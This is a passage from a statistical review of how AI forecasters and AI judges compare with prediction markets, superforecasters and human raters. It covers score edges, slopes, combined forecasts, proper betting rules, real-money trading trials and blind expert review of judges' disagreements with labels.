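Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a live test from January to April 2026, so the answers could not have leaked. Five AI agents each made about 350 forecasts on heavily traded Polymarket questions. The agents could look up the current price and its recent history, so their forecasts were price-aware, and the gaps are much smaller than on Kalshi.

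The top three agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005 in Brier score, but none of these edges is statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov don't report gaps or slopes, so the last two columns of this table give rough estimates, calculated from the edges and their standard errors with the formulas given earlier. These estimates assume that the questions are independent.

| Agent | Score edge ± standard error | Typical gap (points) | Slope ± standard error |
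|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 ± 0.0036 | 8 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 ± 0.0037 | 8 | 0.84 ± 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 ± 0.0035 | 7 | 0.82 ± 0.33 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 ± 0.0017 | 4 | −0.09 ± 0.67 |
| GLM 4.7 | −0.0077 ± 0.0038 | 8 | −0.11 ± 0.30 |

The slopes are more encouraging than the edges. For each of the top three agents, the slope is at least 2.5 standard errors above 0, so their departures from the price seem to have contained information. Their slopes are also consistent with 1, the value for an AI whose departures are right on average. But 350 questions are too few to show that any slope is above 0.5. All five agents also forecast the same events, so a lucky run would have helped several of them at once.

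GLM 4.7's departures were as large as Claude's, but on average the outcomes didn't follow them at all. An agent that moves a good price 8 points for no reason should lose about 0.006, close to the 0.0077 that GLM lost.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe both Grok and GLM as tracking the market price with added noise, based on the agents' written reasoning. The estimated gaps fit this description better for Grok than for GLM, which must have moved far from any price it started with.

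They also split each Brier score into reliability (where lower is better) and resolution (where higher is better):

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
| Market | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |

GLM looks slightly better calibrated than the market, even though it had the worst edge of the five agents. Its loss comes entirely from resolution, because its departures from the market price made its forecasts worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Anyone choosing an agent by calibration error would have preferred GLM to Claude.

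The differences in reliability are probably too small to mean anything. With 350 forecasts in ten ranges, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a reliability term of about 0.006 by chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute Gemini's edge to superior calibration, but chance could easily produce the gap of 0.003 between Gemini and the market.

Results by subject are weaker still. Claude's best edge was +0.0148 on crypto, which accounted for 12 of the 50 rounds. No agent beat the market on geopolitics, but only six rounds covered that subject.

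### Better calibrated than the market

The largest comparison of calibration is in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduces the benchmark Prophet Arena. It covers 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. Each model received the same news summary along with the current prices. These are the results for five of the 23 models:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
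|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market | 0.187 | 0.069 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market, but four of them had worse Brier scores. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error in the table, yet its Brier score was 0.007 worse than the market's. Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, by 0.003, with a margin of error of 0.006 on each score.

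If the market was overconfident, a model could have improved on the market's calibration just by shading prices towards 50%, so the right-hand column doesn't establish that the models' departures from the price were sound. The market may also have been easy to improve on, because the 1,367 events contained 72,136 contracts, about 53 per event, and many of those were probably long shots with little trading.

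The study reports that most models gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Its evidence is a plot of forecasts against prices for contracts that resolved yes, which groups contracts by outcome. Among events that happened, a forecaster who knows less than the market will also tend to give lower probabilities than the market. Plotting all contracts, with outcomes averaged at each gap between forecast and price, would show whether the caution was justified.

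In an experiment on 100 of the events, models that saw only the market data scored slightly worse on average than models that also saw the news. Models that saw neither did much worse. This suggests that most of the models' skill came from the market price. The news also made their scores more consistent.

Timing mattered here, as it did for Lee and colleagues. Several leading models did better than the market well before an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached. The main results leave out forecasts from the last three hours, when the score depends mostly on access to live news.

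### What AI forecasts add to a price

An evaluator can also measure the information in an AI's departures from the market price by fitting two models to past questions. One predicts outcomes from the price alone, and the other from the price and the AI's forecast. The AI's contribution is how much better the second model fits. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) applied this method to 370,972 forecasts on ForecastBench, made between July 2024 and May 2026 by 342 combinations of model and prompt.

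After a correction for small samples, adding the AI's forecast improved log-likelihood by about 0.001 on average, which means it raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about a tenth of a percent. For human superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09, or 9%. The AI forecasts showed no sign of improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-series models.

The human figure comes from one round in July 2024, with 23 people and 56 questions, so the ratio between the human and model figures is very uncertain. Vaticinus also develops its own forecasting systems. But the near-zero figure for the models is based on a lot of data, and it seems inconsistent with slopes of 0.8 or 0.9 on Polymarket.

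The most likely explanation is research. ForecastBench's standard entries are models given a prompt and at most some news, while the Polymarket agents could search the web and finished shortly before the deadline. Vaticinus found that research systems submitted by outside teams added somewhat more than the standard entries, though it calls this signal fragile. Results on Kalshi also support this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 7% higher than the market's with search and 59% higher without it. However, search made scores worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date.

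Models without search forecast much less accurately than any active market. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about questions from the play-money site Manifold. On 208 questions, their average forecast had about twice the Brier score of the market price from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended.

About three-quarters of the questions in that comparison had already resolved by then, so for those the study compares what the models remember with a closing price. The 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended provide a cleaner test. On these, the average forecast scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

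Dominus reports a similar result for ForecastBench as a whole, using data up to August 2026. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, even after correction for multiple tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index without the price in the prompt and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the changes these models made to the price reduced its accuracy on average.

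The best entry was Cassi's system from May 2026, with an edge of 0.022 and an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. That edge is several times larger than any on Polymarket, but it was measured against prices from less heavily traded sources.

Dominus also finds that the average entry does best, relative to the market, where the price is near 50%. This resembles the pattern on Kalshi, but part of it is automatic, because an AI that gives 50% to everything ties with the market when the price is 50% and scores 0.20 worse when the price is 5% and correct. Among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, average performance relative to the market differed by 0.013 between the most and least certain prices, compared with 0.035 for all entries. So a good part of the pattern comes from weak forecasters that don't recognize a settled question.

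Vaticinus used random halves of the questions to estimate a coefficient much like the slope for each model. The models' rankings differed greatly between the two halves, with a reliability of 0.22 compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. The slopes of 0.93 for Claude and 0.82 for Gemini therefore don't show which of the two is better.

### Parity with skilled humans

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 parity finding on a comparison between AI systems and the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench. The p-values for a difference were 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one Google DeepMind entry. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

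These p-values don't establish equality, and the human data are limited. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

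Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison because its Pro Forecasters and bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The bots' score is zero when they tie with the Pros and negative when the Pros do better.

| Season | Score of the top bots against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
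| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the Pro and bot teams on 99 questions, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −4.87 to +2.37. The summer result, which Wilson published in December, was even closer to a tie (p = 0.935). Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, Metaculus says it distrusts claims of parity based on backtests, partly because many of the studies behind those claims report their own leaks.

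When two forecasters have equal Brier scores, the slope is 0.5, which means that where they disagree, outcomes are on average halfway between their forecasts. Metaculus uses a different score, so this is only approximately true of its bots and Pros. Still, if the Pros forecast 30% and the bots forecast 60%, a reader has no good reason to favor either, and 45% is a sensible estimate.

The average could hide types of questions on which one side is usually right. In spring, the bots did better than the Pros on 21 numeric questions (+3.47) and worse on 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and nine multiple-choice ones (−5.02). Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

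The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This happens when one side is more confident. If the Pros give 95% and the bots 90%, the Pros score slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. The 64% therefore doesn't show that the Pros were right in most of the disagreements that mattered.

### Which results concern disagreements

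None of these studies fully tests calibration on a disagreement set. A full test would report the average forecast, the average consensus and the share of events that happened, separately for forecasts above and below the consensus.

| Source | AI forecasters | Could they see the consensus? | Results on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Ten models, October 2025 to January 2026 | No | Win rates and Brier scores for Claude Opus 4.5, in three of four price tiers |
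| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Five agents, January to April 2026 | Yes | None, though the standard errors imply typical gaps |
| *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | 23 models, events up to October 2025 | Yes | Forecasts against prices, for contracts that resolved yes |
| *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* | 15 models without search, questions up to March 2026 | No | None |
| Vaticinus | 342 configurations, July 2024 to May 2026 | Some could | Information beyond the price, over all questions |
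| Dominus | 527 entries, up to August 2026 | Mostly | Edge by level of the price, not by gap |
| Metaculus | 173 bots in spring 2026 | Not the Pros' forecasts | Share of questions won |

Most of these benchmarks already have the data for the full test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov record every forecast and price on a public blockchain, Lee and colleagues have released the code and markets for their forecasts, and ForecastBench publishes its forecast files. Somebody could plot the gaps without running any new models. But the results would describe models that are now about a year old. The systems with the most detailed results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from 2025.

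### Too confident or too cautious

Results seem to conflict on whether AI forecasters are overconfident or too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident on Nel's 300 questions, but Prophet Arena's models seemed too cautious, and the bots on Metaculus look more cautious than the Pros.

The information available to the models probably explains much of this. Nel's models had neither prices nor news, and they relied too much on memory. Prophet Arena's models were given market prices, often close to 0 or 100%, and made less extreme forecasts. Better models seem to have less of this problem. OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model on Prophet Arena, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

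Good Judgment describes a cautious AI forecast made before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025. Superforecasters held at 100% for a cut and the market was in the low 90s, while an AI system that the Financial Times was testing dipped below 90% before it caught up. The AI's written reasoning listed market-based trackers among its main anchors, so the market's odds may partly explain its caution.

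One event can't show that 100% was the better forecast, since a forecaster who always rounds up to 100% looks good until an event it called certain doesn't happen. Over the newspaper's full backtest from November 2024, the AI did about as well as the market.

On the near-certain Kalshi markets, Claude was both too cautious and overconfident. If the market gave an event 95% and Claude gave it 41%, Claude was too cautious about an event that was almost settled. It was also overconfident, because it gave a 59% chance that the event would not happen, when the chance of that was about 20%. A user who corrected for overconfidence by moving this forecast towards 50% would barely change it, whereas moving it towards the market price would remove most of the error.

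### When both sides are wrong

A small gap between an AI's forecast and the consensus doesn't show that the forecast is right, because both can make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues found that the models' errors were somewhat correlated with the market's. The correlation was 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.41 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the highest of the ten models. Some of this correlation arises because hard questions are hard for everyone. The rest could come from shared sources, and the correlation is likely to be higher when the AI can see the market price.

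Informed opinion about the progress of AI forecasting can be far off. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues quoted two recent guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best humans, but in August 2026 he wrote that they were close. On August 20, bots held three of the top five places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots.

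An AI that had read the commentary of 2025 could easily have agreed with Silver, and the small gap between their forecasts would have looked reassuring. A test limited to disagreements would have excluded this question. Forecasts near the consensus therefore need a separate calibration check against outcomes, with the same care taken over linked questions.

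## What combined forecasts and betting results add

Few benchmarks score an AI's disagreements with the consensus separately, but an AI's weight in a combined forecast and its profit from betting against market prices depend only on those disagreements. When the AI and the consensus give the same probability, averaging them changes nothing and there is no bet to place.

### The weight an AI earns

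A combined forecast gives a weight w to the AI's forecast and the rest to the consensus. The best weight is the slope b. If b is 0, the consensus encompasses the AI, and if b is 1, the reverse is true. If b is between 0 and 1, combining the two with that weight beats either alone, so the best combination can still give substantial weight to the forecaster with the worse score.

If D is the average squared gap, the combination improves on the consensus's Brier score by

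w(2b − w) × D.

The gain is largest at w = b, where it equals b²D, and falls to zero at w = 2b. If the slope b is 0.3, a user who moves halfway from the consensus to the AI's forecast still gains a little, but one who adopts the AI's forecast does worse than the consensus.

The slopes of 0.87 and 0.33 in *AIA Forecaster* are weights of this kind, from a regression that also keeps both weights at zero or above. The 0.87 comes from only 76 ForecastBench questions and has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. On those questions, the AI's Brier score was 0.075 alone and 0.079 when combined with the price, with the weights for each question fitted to all the others. Adding the price therefore didn't improve the AI's score, though the AI had probably already seen the price.

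On 1,610 questions from liquid markets, the price alone scored 0.111, better than the AI's 0.126. Combining them, with a weight of 0.33 on the AI, scored 0.106, better than either alone. The identity between score edge and slope implies a typical gap of 21 points between the AI and the price. That makes b²D about 0.005, which matches the improvement from 0.111 to 0.106.

The 1,610 questions are five snapshots of each of 322 markets. The interval for the weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, about as wide as 322 independent questions would give, so the repeats don't seem to have made it too narrow. Leaked answers are a bigger worry because this was a backtest. If the AI had seen leaked answers to about 100 of the questions while the price was near 50%, those questions alone could produce a weight of a third. In a live test in August 2025, where leaks were impossible and the AI couldn't see the price,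 it scored 0.100 on 64 markets and the price scored 0.111. The AI's better score is encouraging, but 64 markets are too few to show a real difference.

### When the AI has already seen the price

An AI that sees the market price can still overreact to what it reads, though in principle its forecasts should need no further adjustment. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, studied 856 Kalshi contracts that pay out if a company uses a particular word on its earnings call. A week before each call, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the price, recent news and the transcript of the previous call, and told it to start from the price and revise it.

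GPT-5.1 scored 0.1470, worse than the market price's 0.1402. A mixture of the two with 70% weight on the price scored 0.1392, slightly better than the price alone. These three scores imply that GPT-5.1 typically differed from the price by 12 percentage points, with a slope of 0.27, so it moved nearly four times as far from the price as its evidence justified.

The mixture's advantage of 0.001 may be due to chance. The slope's standard error would be about 0.11 if the contracts were independent, but they come from only 70 calls, and one unusual call can settle a dozen contracts.

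The wording of the prompt mattered more than combining the forecasts. The score was 0.1674 when the prompt listed the price as one more fact and did not tell the model to start from it.

On 70 of the contracts, GPT-5.1 and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. GPT-5.1 was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only one of the 14 where the price was above 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on Kalshi. Lee and colleagues suggest letting the weights in a combined forecast depend on the price and the time left.

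### When one side adds nothing

Some AI forecasters earn no weight at all. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark from November, averaged the forecasts of four models and mixed the average with the market price:

| Weight on the models | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 (price alone) | 0.199 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.205 |
| 1 (models alone) | 0.224 |

These scores imply a slope of about 0.02. On the final forecast for each question, the implied slope is slightly negative.

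The reverse can happen in a weak market. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) combined prices on US flu hospitalizations with the FluSight ensemble, which pools the forecasts of many disease models. The combination gave all the weight to the ensemble and none to the prices. But there were only 16 markets, all on running totals from a single flu season, so one surprise could have affected many of them.

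With a weight between 0 and 1, the combined forecast also always lies between the two originals, so it can't be more extreme than both when they support each other. In the two-signal example, the event happens 90% of the time when the AI gives 70% and the crowd 80%. Over all 1,000 questions, the best fixed weight gives a Brier score of 0.154, while multiplying the odds from the two forecasts gives 0.143.

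*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* avoids this limitation by regressing outcomes on the log-odds of the forecast and the market price, with weights that don't have to add up to one. For 23 superforecasters on ForecastBench, the weight on the human forecast was 0.62, and the weight on the price was indistinguishable from zero.

This regression becomes unreliable when an AI sees the price, because the AI's forecast and the price are then often so similar that it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In matched runs of 17 models, adding the price to the prompt typically lowered the weight on the AI's forecast by 0.19, although the forecast added no less information beyond the price. When an AI has seen the price, the improvement in the combined forecast is therefore a better measure of what the AI adds than its weight.

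### Why profit and accuracy come apart

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that profit tests something different from accuracy. Profit looks like a direct test of disagreements because a trader bets only when her forecast differs from the price.

Suppose an AI gives an event a 90% chance, the market price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. The AI is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, so the AI has the worse expected Brier score, 0.33 compared with 0.25. But the AI is right that the price is too low, so a trader who follows it makes money by paying 50 cents for contracts that pay out 60 cents on average.

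The slope in this example is 0.25. An AI needs a slope above 0.5 to beat the consensus on score, but only a slope above 0 to make money before costs. Gu and colleagues derive an identity that connects the two. If a trader buys 2(p − q) contracts on each question, or that many on the opposite side when the gap is negative, then

profit = score edge + squared gap.

In the example, she buys 0.8 contracts and expects to earn 10 cents on each, or 0.08 in total. The sum of the score edge (−0.08) and the squared gap (0.16) is also 0.08. The average profit over many questions is 2bD, so it has the same sign as the slope.

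An accurate forecaster can also lose money. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, an event has three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Market | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| True chance | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The AI and the market are both badly wrong, but the AI is closer, with squared errors that sum to 1.12 compared with the market's 1.33. A trader who bets only on the largest gap buys A for 10 cents when it is worth 5, and loses half her stake on average. The AI's advantage comes from its lower forecast for B. Under the 2(p − q) rule, she would also bet heavily against B and come out ahead.

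On yes-or-no questions, a trader who follows an accurate AI can lose money if she sizes her bets badly. Suppose the AI's forecast is 40 points above the price on one question and exactly right. On nine others, its forecast is 5 points above the price, but the true chance is 5 points below the price. The AI's average score is still better than the market's. Yet a trader who buys one contract on each question will, on average, gain 40 cents on the first and lose a total of 45 cents on the other nine. If she instead buys in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price, her average gain on the first question is much larger than her combined losses on the others.

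Gu and colleagues call this "proper betting" because every strictly proper score has a similar betting rule. They prove that no other strategy, apart from trivial variations such as doubling every stake, guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecaster has the better expected score. The guarantee assumes a liquid market, where the trader's own orders barely move the price.

A popular alternative is the Kelly criterion, under which the trader stakes the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of her money. This makes her wealth grow fastest if her forecast is the true probability. With a forecast of 90%, a price of 50% and a true chance of 60%, she stakes 80% of her money, and her wealth typically shrinks by about a quarter with each bet. If she first corrects the forecast to 60%, she stakes 20% and her wealth grows. A Kelly bettor therefore needs to know roughly what the slope is, not just that it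 is positive.

### What AI forecasts would have earned

Gu and colleagues applied their rule to 94,453 AI forecasts on past Kalshi and Polymarket events. They used the actual buying and selling prices but assumed that the bets wouldn't move them. These are the results for seven of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, as a percentage of the money staked:

| Forecaster | Return | Part from score edge | Part from squared gaps | Implied slope |
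|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +38.9 | +11.7 | +27.2 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +29.0 | +12.3 | +16.7 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +26.7 | +10.9 | +15.9 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | +16.8 | −15.4 | +32.2 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K3 | +4.8 | −15.0 | +19.9 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 | −65.0 | +64.8 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −6.8 | −52.4 | +45.6 | −0.07 |

The slope in the last column follows from the identity and equals the return divided by twice the part from squared gaps. The slope covers only forecasts far enough from the price to lead to a bet.

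GPT-5.5 with prompt B is a real example of an AI that scores worse than the consensus but still makes money betting. The 95% interval for its return is 2% to 33%. But with two other prompts, the same model's returns were 7.3% and −0.2%, neither clearly different from zero. A user who picks the best of several prompts after seeing the results will overestimate the slope.

Bet sizing made a large difference to the better forecasters' returns. Claude Fable 5 returned 29% under the rule, but only about 2% with equal stakes on every market, and it lost about 5% when the stakes were larger for smaller gaps. Its large disagreements were therefore more profitable than its small ones. Older models showed the opposite pattern. A group that included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 won over half of its bets when the forecast was near the price, but under 30% when the gap was around 50 points.

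Average calibration was a poor guide to returns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar calibration errors, at 1.3 and 1.1 points, but GPT-5.2 lost 4.4% while Claude Opus 4.6 made 17.5%. However, these returns came from different sets of markets and different versions of the rule.

### Trials with real money

The same team then let Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, with stakes set by the rule. The program updated its forecasts and adjusted its positions every two hours. It turned $200 into $360.67, an 80% return, after paying $26.31 in fees.

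This shows that the rule can work with real spreads and fees, but much of the return came from luck. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The paper attributes 72 points of the 80% to score edge and only 8 to squared gaps. For an AI with a slope of 1, the two parts would be equal, so prices must have moved in this AI's favour by far more than its forecasts implied. The team also excluded a market on the top AI model because the market's rules didn't name a ranking, which went beyond the team's general exclusion criteria. Kagan works for Kalshi, which earns fees from trading.

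*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which six models were given $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January to March 2026. All six lost money, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. The same models also traded on Polymarket for about a month and lost 1.1% on average.

Both trials included Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models chose their own trades and stakes every 15 to 45 minutes, up to 15% of the account per market. On Kalshi they could trade only a fixed list of 29 series, including weather, stock indices and cryptocurrencies. The two trials also ran in different months, and with a single run of each model, luck could have had a large effect on the results.

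A loss doesn't show that an AI's disagreements are worthless, because small gaps rarely cover the cost of trading. Fees in the $200 trial came to about 1 cent per contract. If a trader also pays 3 cents more than the midpoint, she needs an average edge of 4 cents per contract to break even. With a slope of 0.3, that requires a gap of more than 13 points. A gap too small for her to profit from could be useful to a policy office, which has no trading costs.

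Companies that sell AI forecasts report the most impressive results. Alexander reports that the founder of Preseen said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall moves. Alexander believes both claims, but neither comes with a record of forecasts and prices that outsiders could check. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to say so.

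Even if the Kalshi story is accurate, it is weak evidence about the slope on a typical question, because a trader can search thousands of markets for obvious mistakes and ignore the rest. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and rivals were competing for what was left. Preseen's public results are more mixed. One of its bots came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup but was around 40th partway through the summer one.

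### How far to move towards the AI

For someone who has both forecasts, the slope gives a simple rule:

best estimate = consensus + slope × gap.

In the earlier ceasefire example, the market gave 30% and the AI 60%. With the slope of 0.33 that *AIA Forecaster* found for liquid markets, the best estimate is again about 40%. The interval for the slope, 0.12 to 0.47, gives estimates from 34% to 44%.

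That range reflects only the uncertainty in the average slope across all liquid markets, and the slope for ceasefires could differ from that average. If slopes vary between kinds of question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the range widens to between 27% and 53%.

A policy office that has to decide today should still act on 40%. If it can wait, it can use the range to judge whether to look for more evidence first. More evidence isn't needed if the office would change its plans only above 70%, because no plausible slope would affect the decision. But if it would change them above 45%, better evidence about the AI's record on similar questions could reverse the decision, so a few days of research may be worthwhile.

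The rule still helps despite moderate errors. According to the formula for the gain, a user who moves half as far as she should, or one and a half times as far, keeps three-quarters of the possible improvement. If she moves twice as far as she should, she loses all of it.

A user needs a slope estimated under conditions similar to her own. A slope estimated for a price-blind AI will usually be too low for a price-aware one that uses the price well. The slope can also vary with the price. Lee and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 imply slopes of at least 0.74 for near-even markets and about 0.27 for near-certain ones. With those slopes, if the AI is 25 points above the price, the best estimate is about 69% when the price is 50% and 12% when it is 5%. The user's own record is better evidence if it is long enough. But with 25 disagreements of 20 points, the standard error is up to 0.5,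 so she should stay close to the published figure.

A reader should defer to the consensus if the AI's past disagreements on similar questions had a slope near zero, as in *ForecastGym*, or if its reasoning contains a mistake that accounts for the gap. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a trading agent that gave Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress in 2026, when the price was 20%. With a slope of 0.33, the best estimate would be 31%. But the agent's explanation included the false claim that the elections had already taken place and the Republicans had won, so its forecast gives no reason to move from 20%.

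An explanation can also justify moving much further than the average slope suggests. In one of Gu and colleagues' live trades, the question was whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve stood at 415.44 million, but the government had announced a large release of oil, so the contract cost only 12 cents. According to Gemini 3 Pro's explanation, the official weekly figure records the level at 7 a.m. on Friday, and the government had awarded the first contracts only that Friday, so the next report would still show the old level. Anyone could check both dates in a few minutes. The next day's report showed the reserve unchanged, and the price rose to 87 cents.

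## AI judges that disagree with human raters

Language models also make judgments that no future event will prove right or wrong. An AI judge is a model that grades an answer, picks the better of two outputs or labels content, for example as toxic. Developers use AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Most AI judges can give a confidence for each judgment, either as a stated number or as the probability the model assigns to its chosen label.

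Evaluators usually check an AI judge against human raters. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, at least two people marked each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, with a third to break ties. The judge matched the resulting label 92.67% of the time. This score counts all 22 disagreements as the judge's mistakes.

### Why every departure counts as an error

When an AI forecaster disagrees with a market, the event shows which was closer. For an AI judge, the human majority is both the consensus and the outcome, so the judge is counted as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority. Its success rate on those items is always 0%, whether its confidence was 51% or 99%, and the slope is always 0. Looking only at these items is another case of grouping by outcome.

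The majority of human raters can be wrong quite often. If three raters each get 80% of items right and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A perfect judge scored against that majority would get 90%, marked wrong only on the items the majority got wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes independent of the raters', would disagree with the majority on 18% of items and be right on about half of them.

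The choice of raters also decides what counts as an error. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of the three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so their ratings weren't just noise, and the experts' scores predicted them no better than the judge's did. Many of the judge's scores would count as errors by one group's standard but as correct by the other's.

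### Tasks with checkable answers

An evaluator can avoid the problem by using questions with known answers, such as maths problems or programs that pass or fail their tests. The evaluator can then check both the raters and the judge against an independent standard, and measure calibration where they disagree in the same way as for forecasts.

People mostly want AI judges for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which have no answer key, and a good record on checkable tasks may not carry over to them. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the correct answer in 90.9% of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of objective correctness. But when it had to spot false statements in 200 general responses without reference text, it matched the human labels only 56% of the time, although its average confidence was 96%.

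### Asking experts who was right

Where there is no answer key, experts can review the disagreements. Suppose an AI judge disagrees with the human majority on 120 of 1,000 items. Experts review a random 60 of these, without knowing which verdict came from the judge, and agree with the judge on 27.

The judge's success rate is 27/60, or 45%, with an exact 95% interval from 32% to 58%. For this batch of 120 alone, the interval narrows to about 36% to 54%, because the experts have already seen half of the items. If the judge's average confidence on the 60 items was 85%, the experts should have sided with it on about 51, so it was overconfident by 40 points. But the majority did not do clearly better than the judge, since the interval includes 50%.

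An evaluator who has the individual votes can also compute the slope. Suppose three raters split 2–1 on each of the 60 items, and treat the one vote for the judge's answer as a 33% chance that the judge was right. The slope is (45 − 33) / (85 − 33), or 0.23, with an interval from about 0 to 0.5. A user who treats vote shares as probabilities should move roughly a quarter of the way towards the judge's confidence.

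A success rate of 45% should also be compared with a human rater's. A majority of three people is noisy, so a fourth person who disagreed with it would sometimes be right. To measure this, the evaluator can mix in items on which a fourth human rater disagreed with the majority, and compare how often the experts side with that rater and with the AI judge.

Li and colleagues ran a blind review of this kind in 2026. They compared two judges: GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a cheap model that returns only label probabilities. From 990 benchmark items, a team member reviewed all 163 on which either judge departed from the supplied label, plus 20 on which both matched it. The reviewer saw no labels or verdicts, and the paired answers came in shuffled order. Both judges departed from the label on 55 items:

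| Benchmark | Items | Review sided with the judges | Review sided with the label | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (is an answer supported by the evidence?) | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| RewardBench (which response is better?) | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| JudgeBench (which answer is correct?) | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

When the items on which only GPT-6 departed from the label are included, the review upheld 28 of GPT-6's 32 departures on HaluEval but 2 of 24 on JudgeBench, where 17 were undecided. An evaluator therefore can't infer much about one task from the success rate on another. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count undecided items, because leaving them out would change GPT-6's JudgeBench result from 2 of 24 to 2 of 7.

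The review also changed the calibration results. On the 240 HaluEval answers, GPT-6's expected calibration error was 0.123 against the supplied labels and 0.010 against the corrected ones, so most of its apparent overconfidence came from faulty labels.

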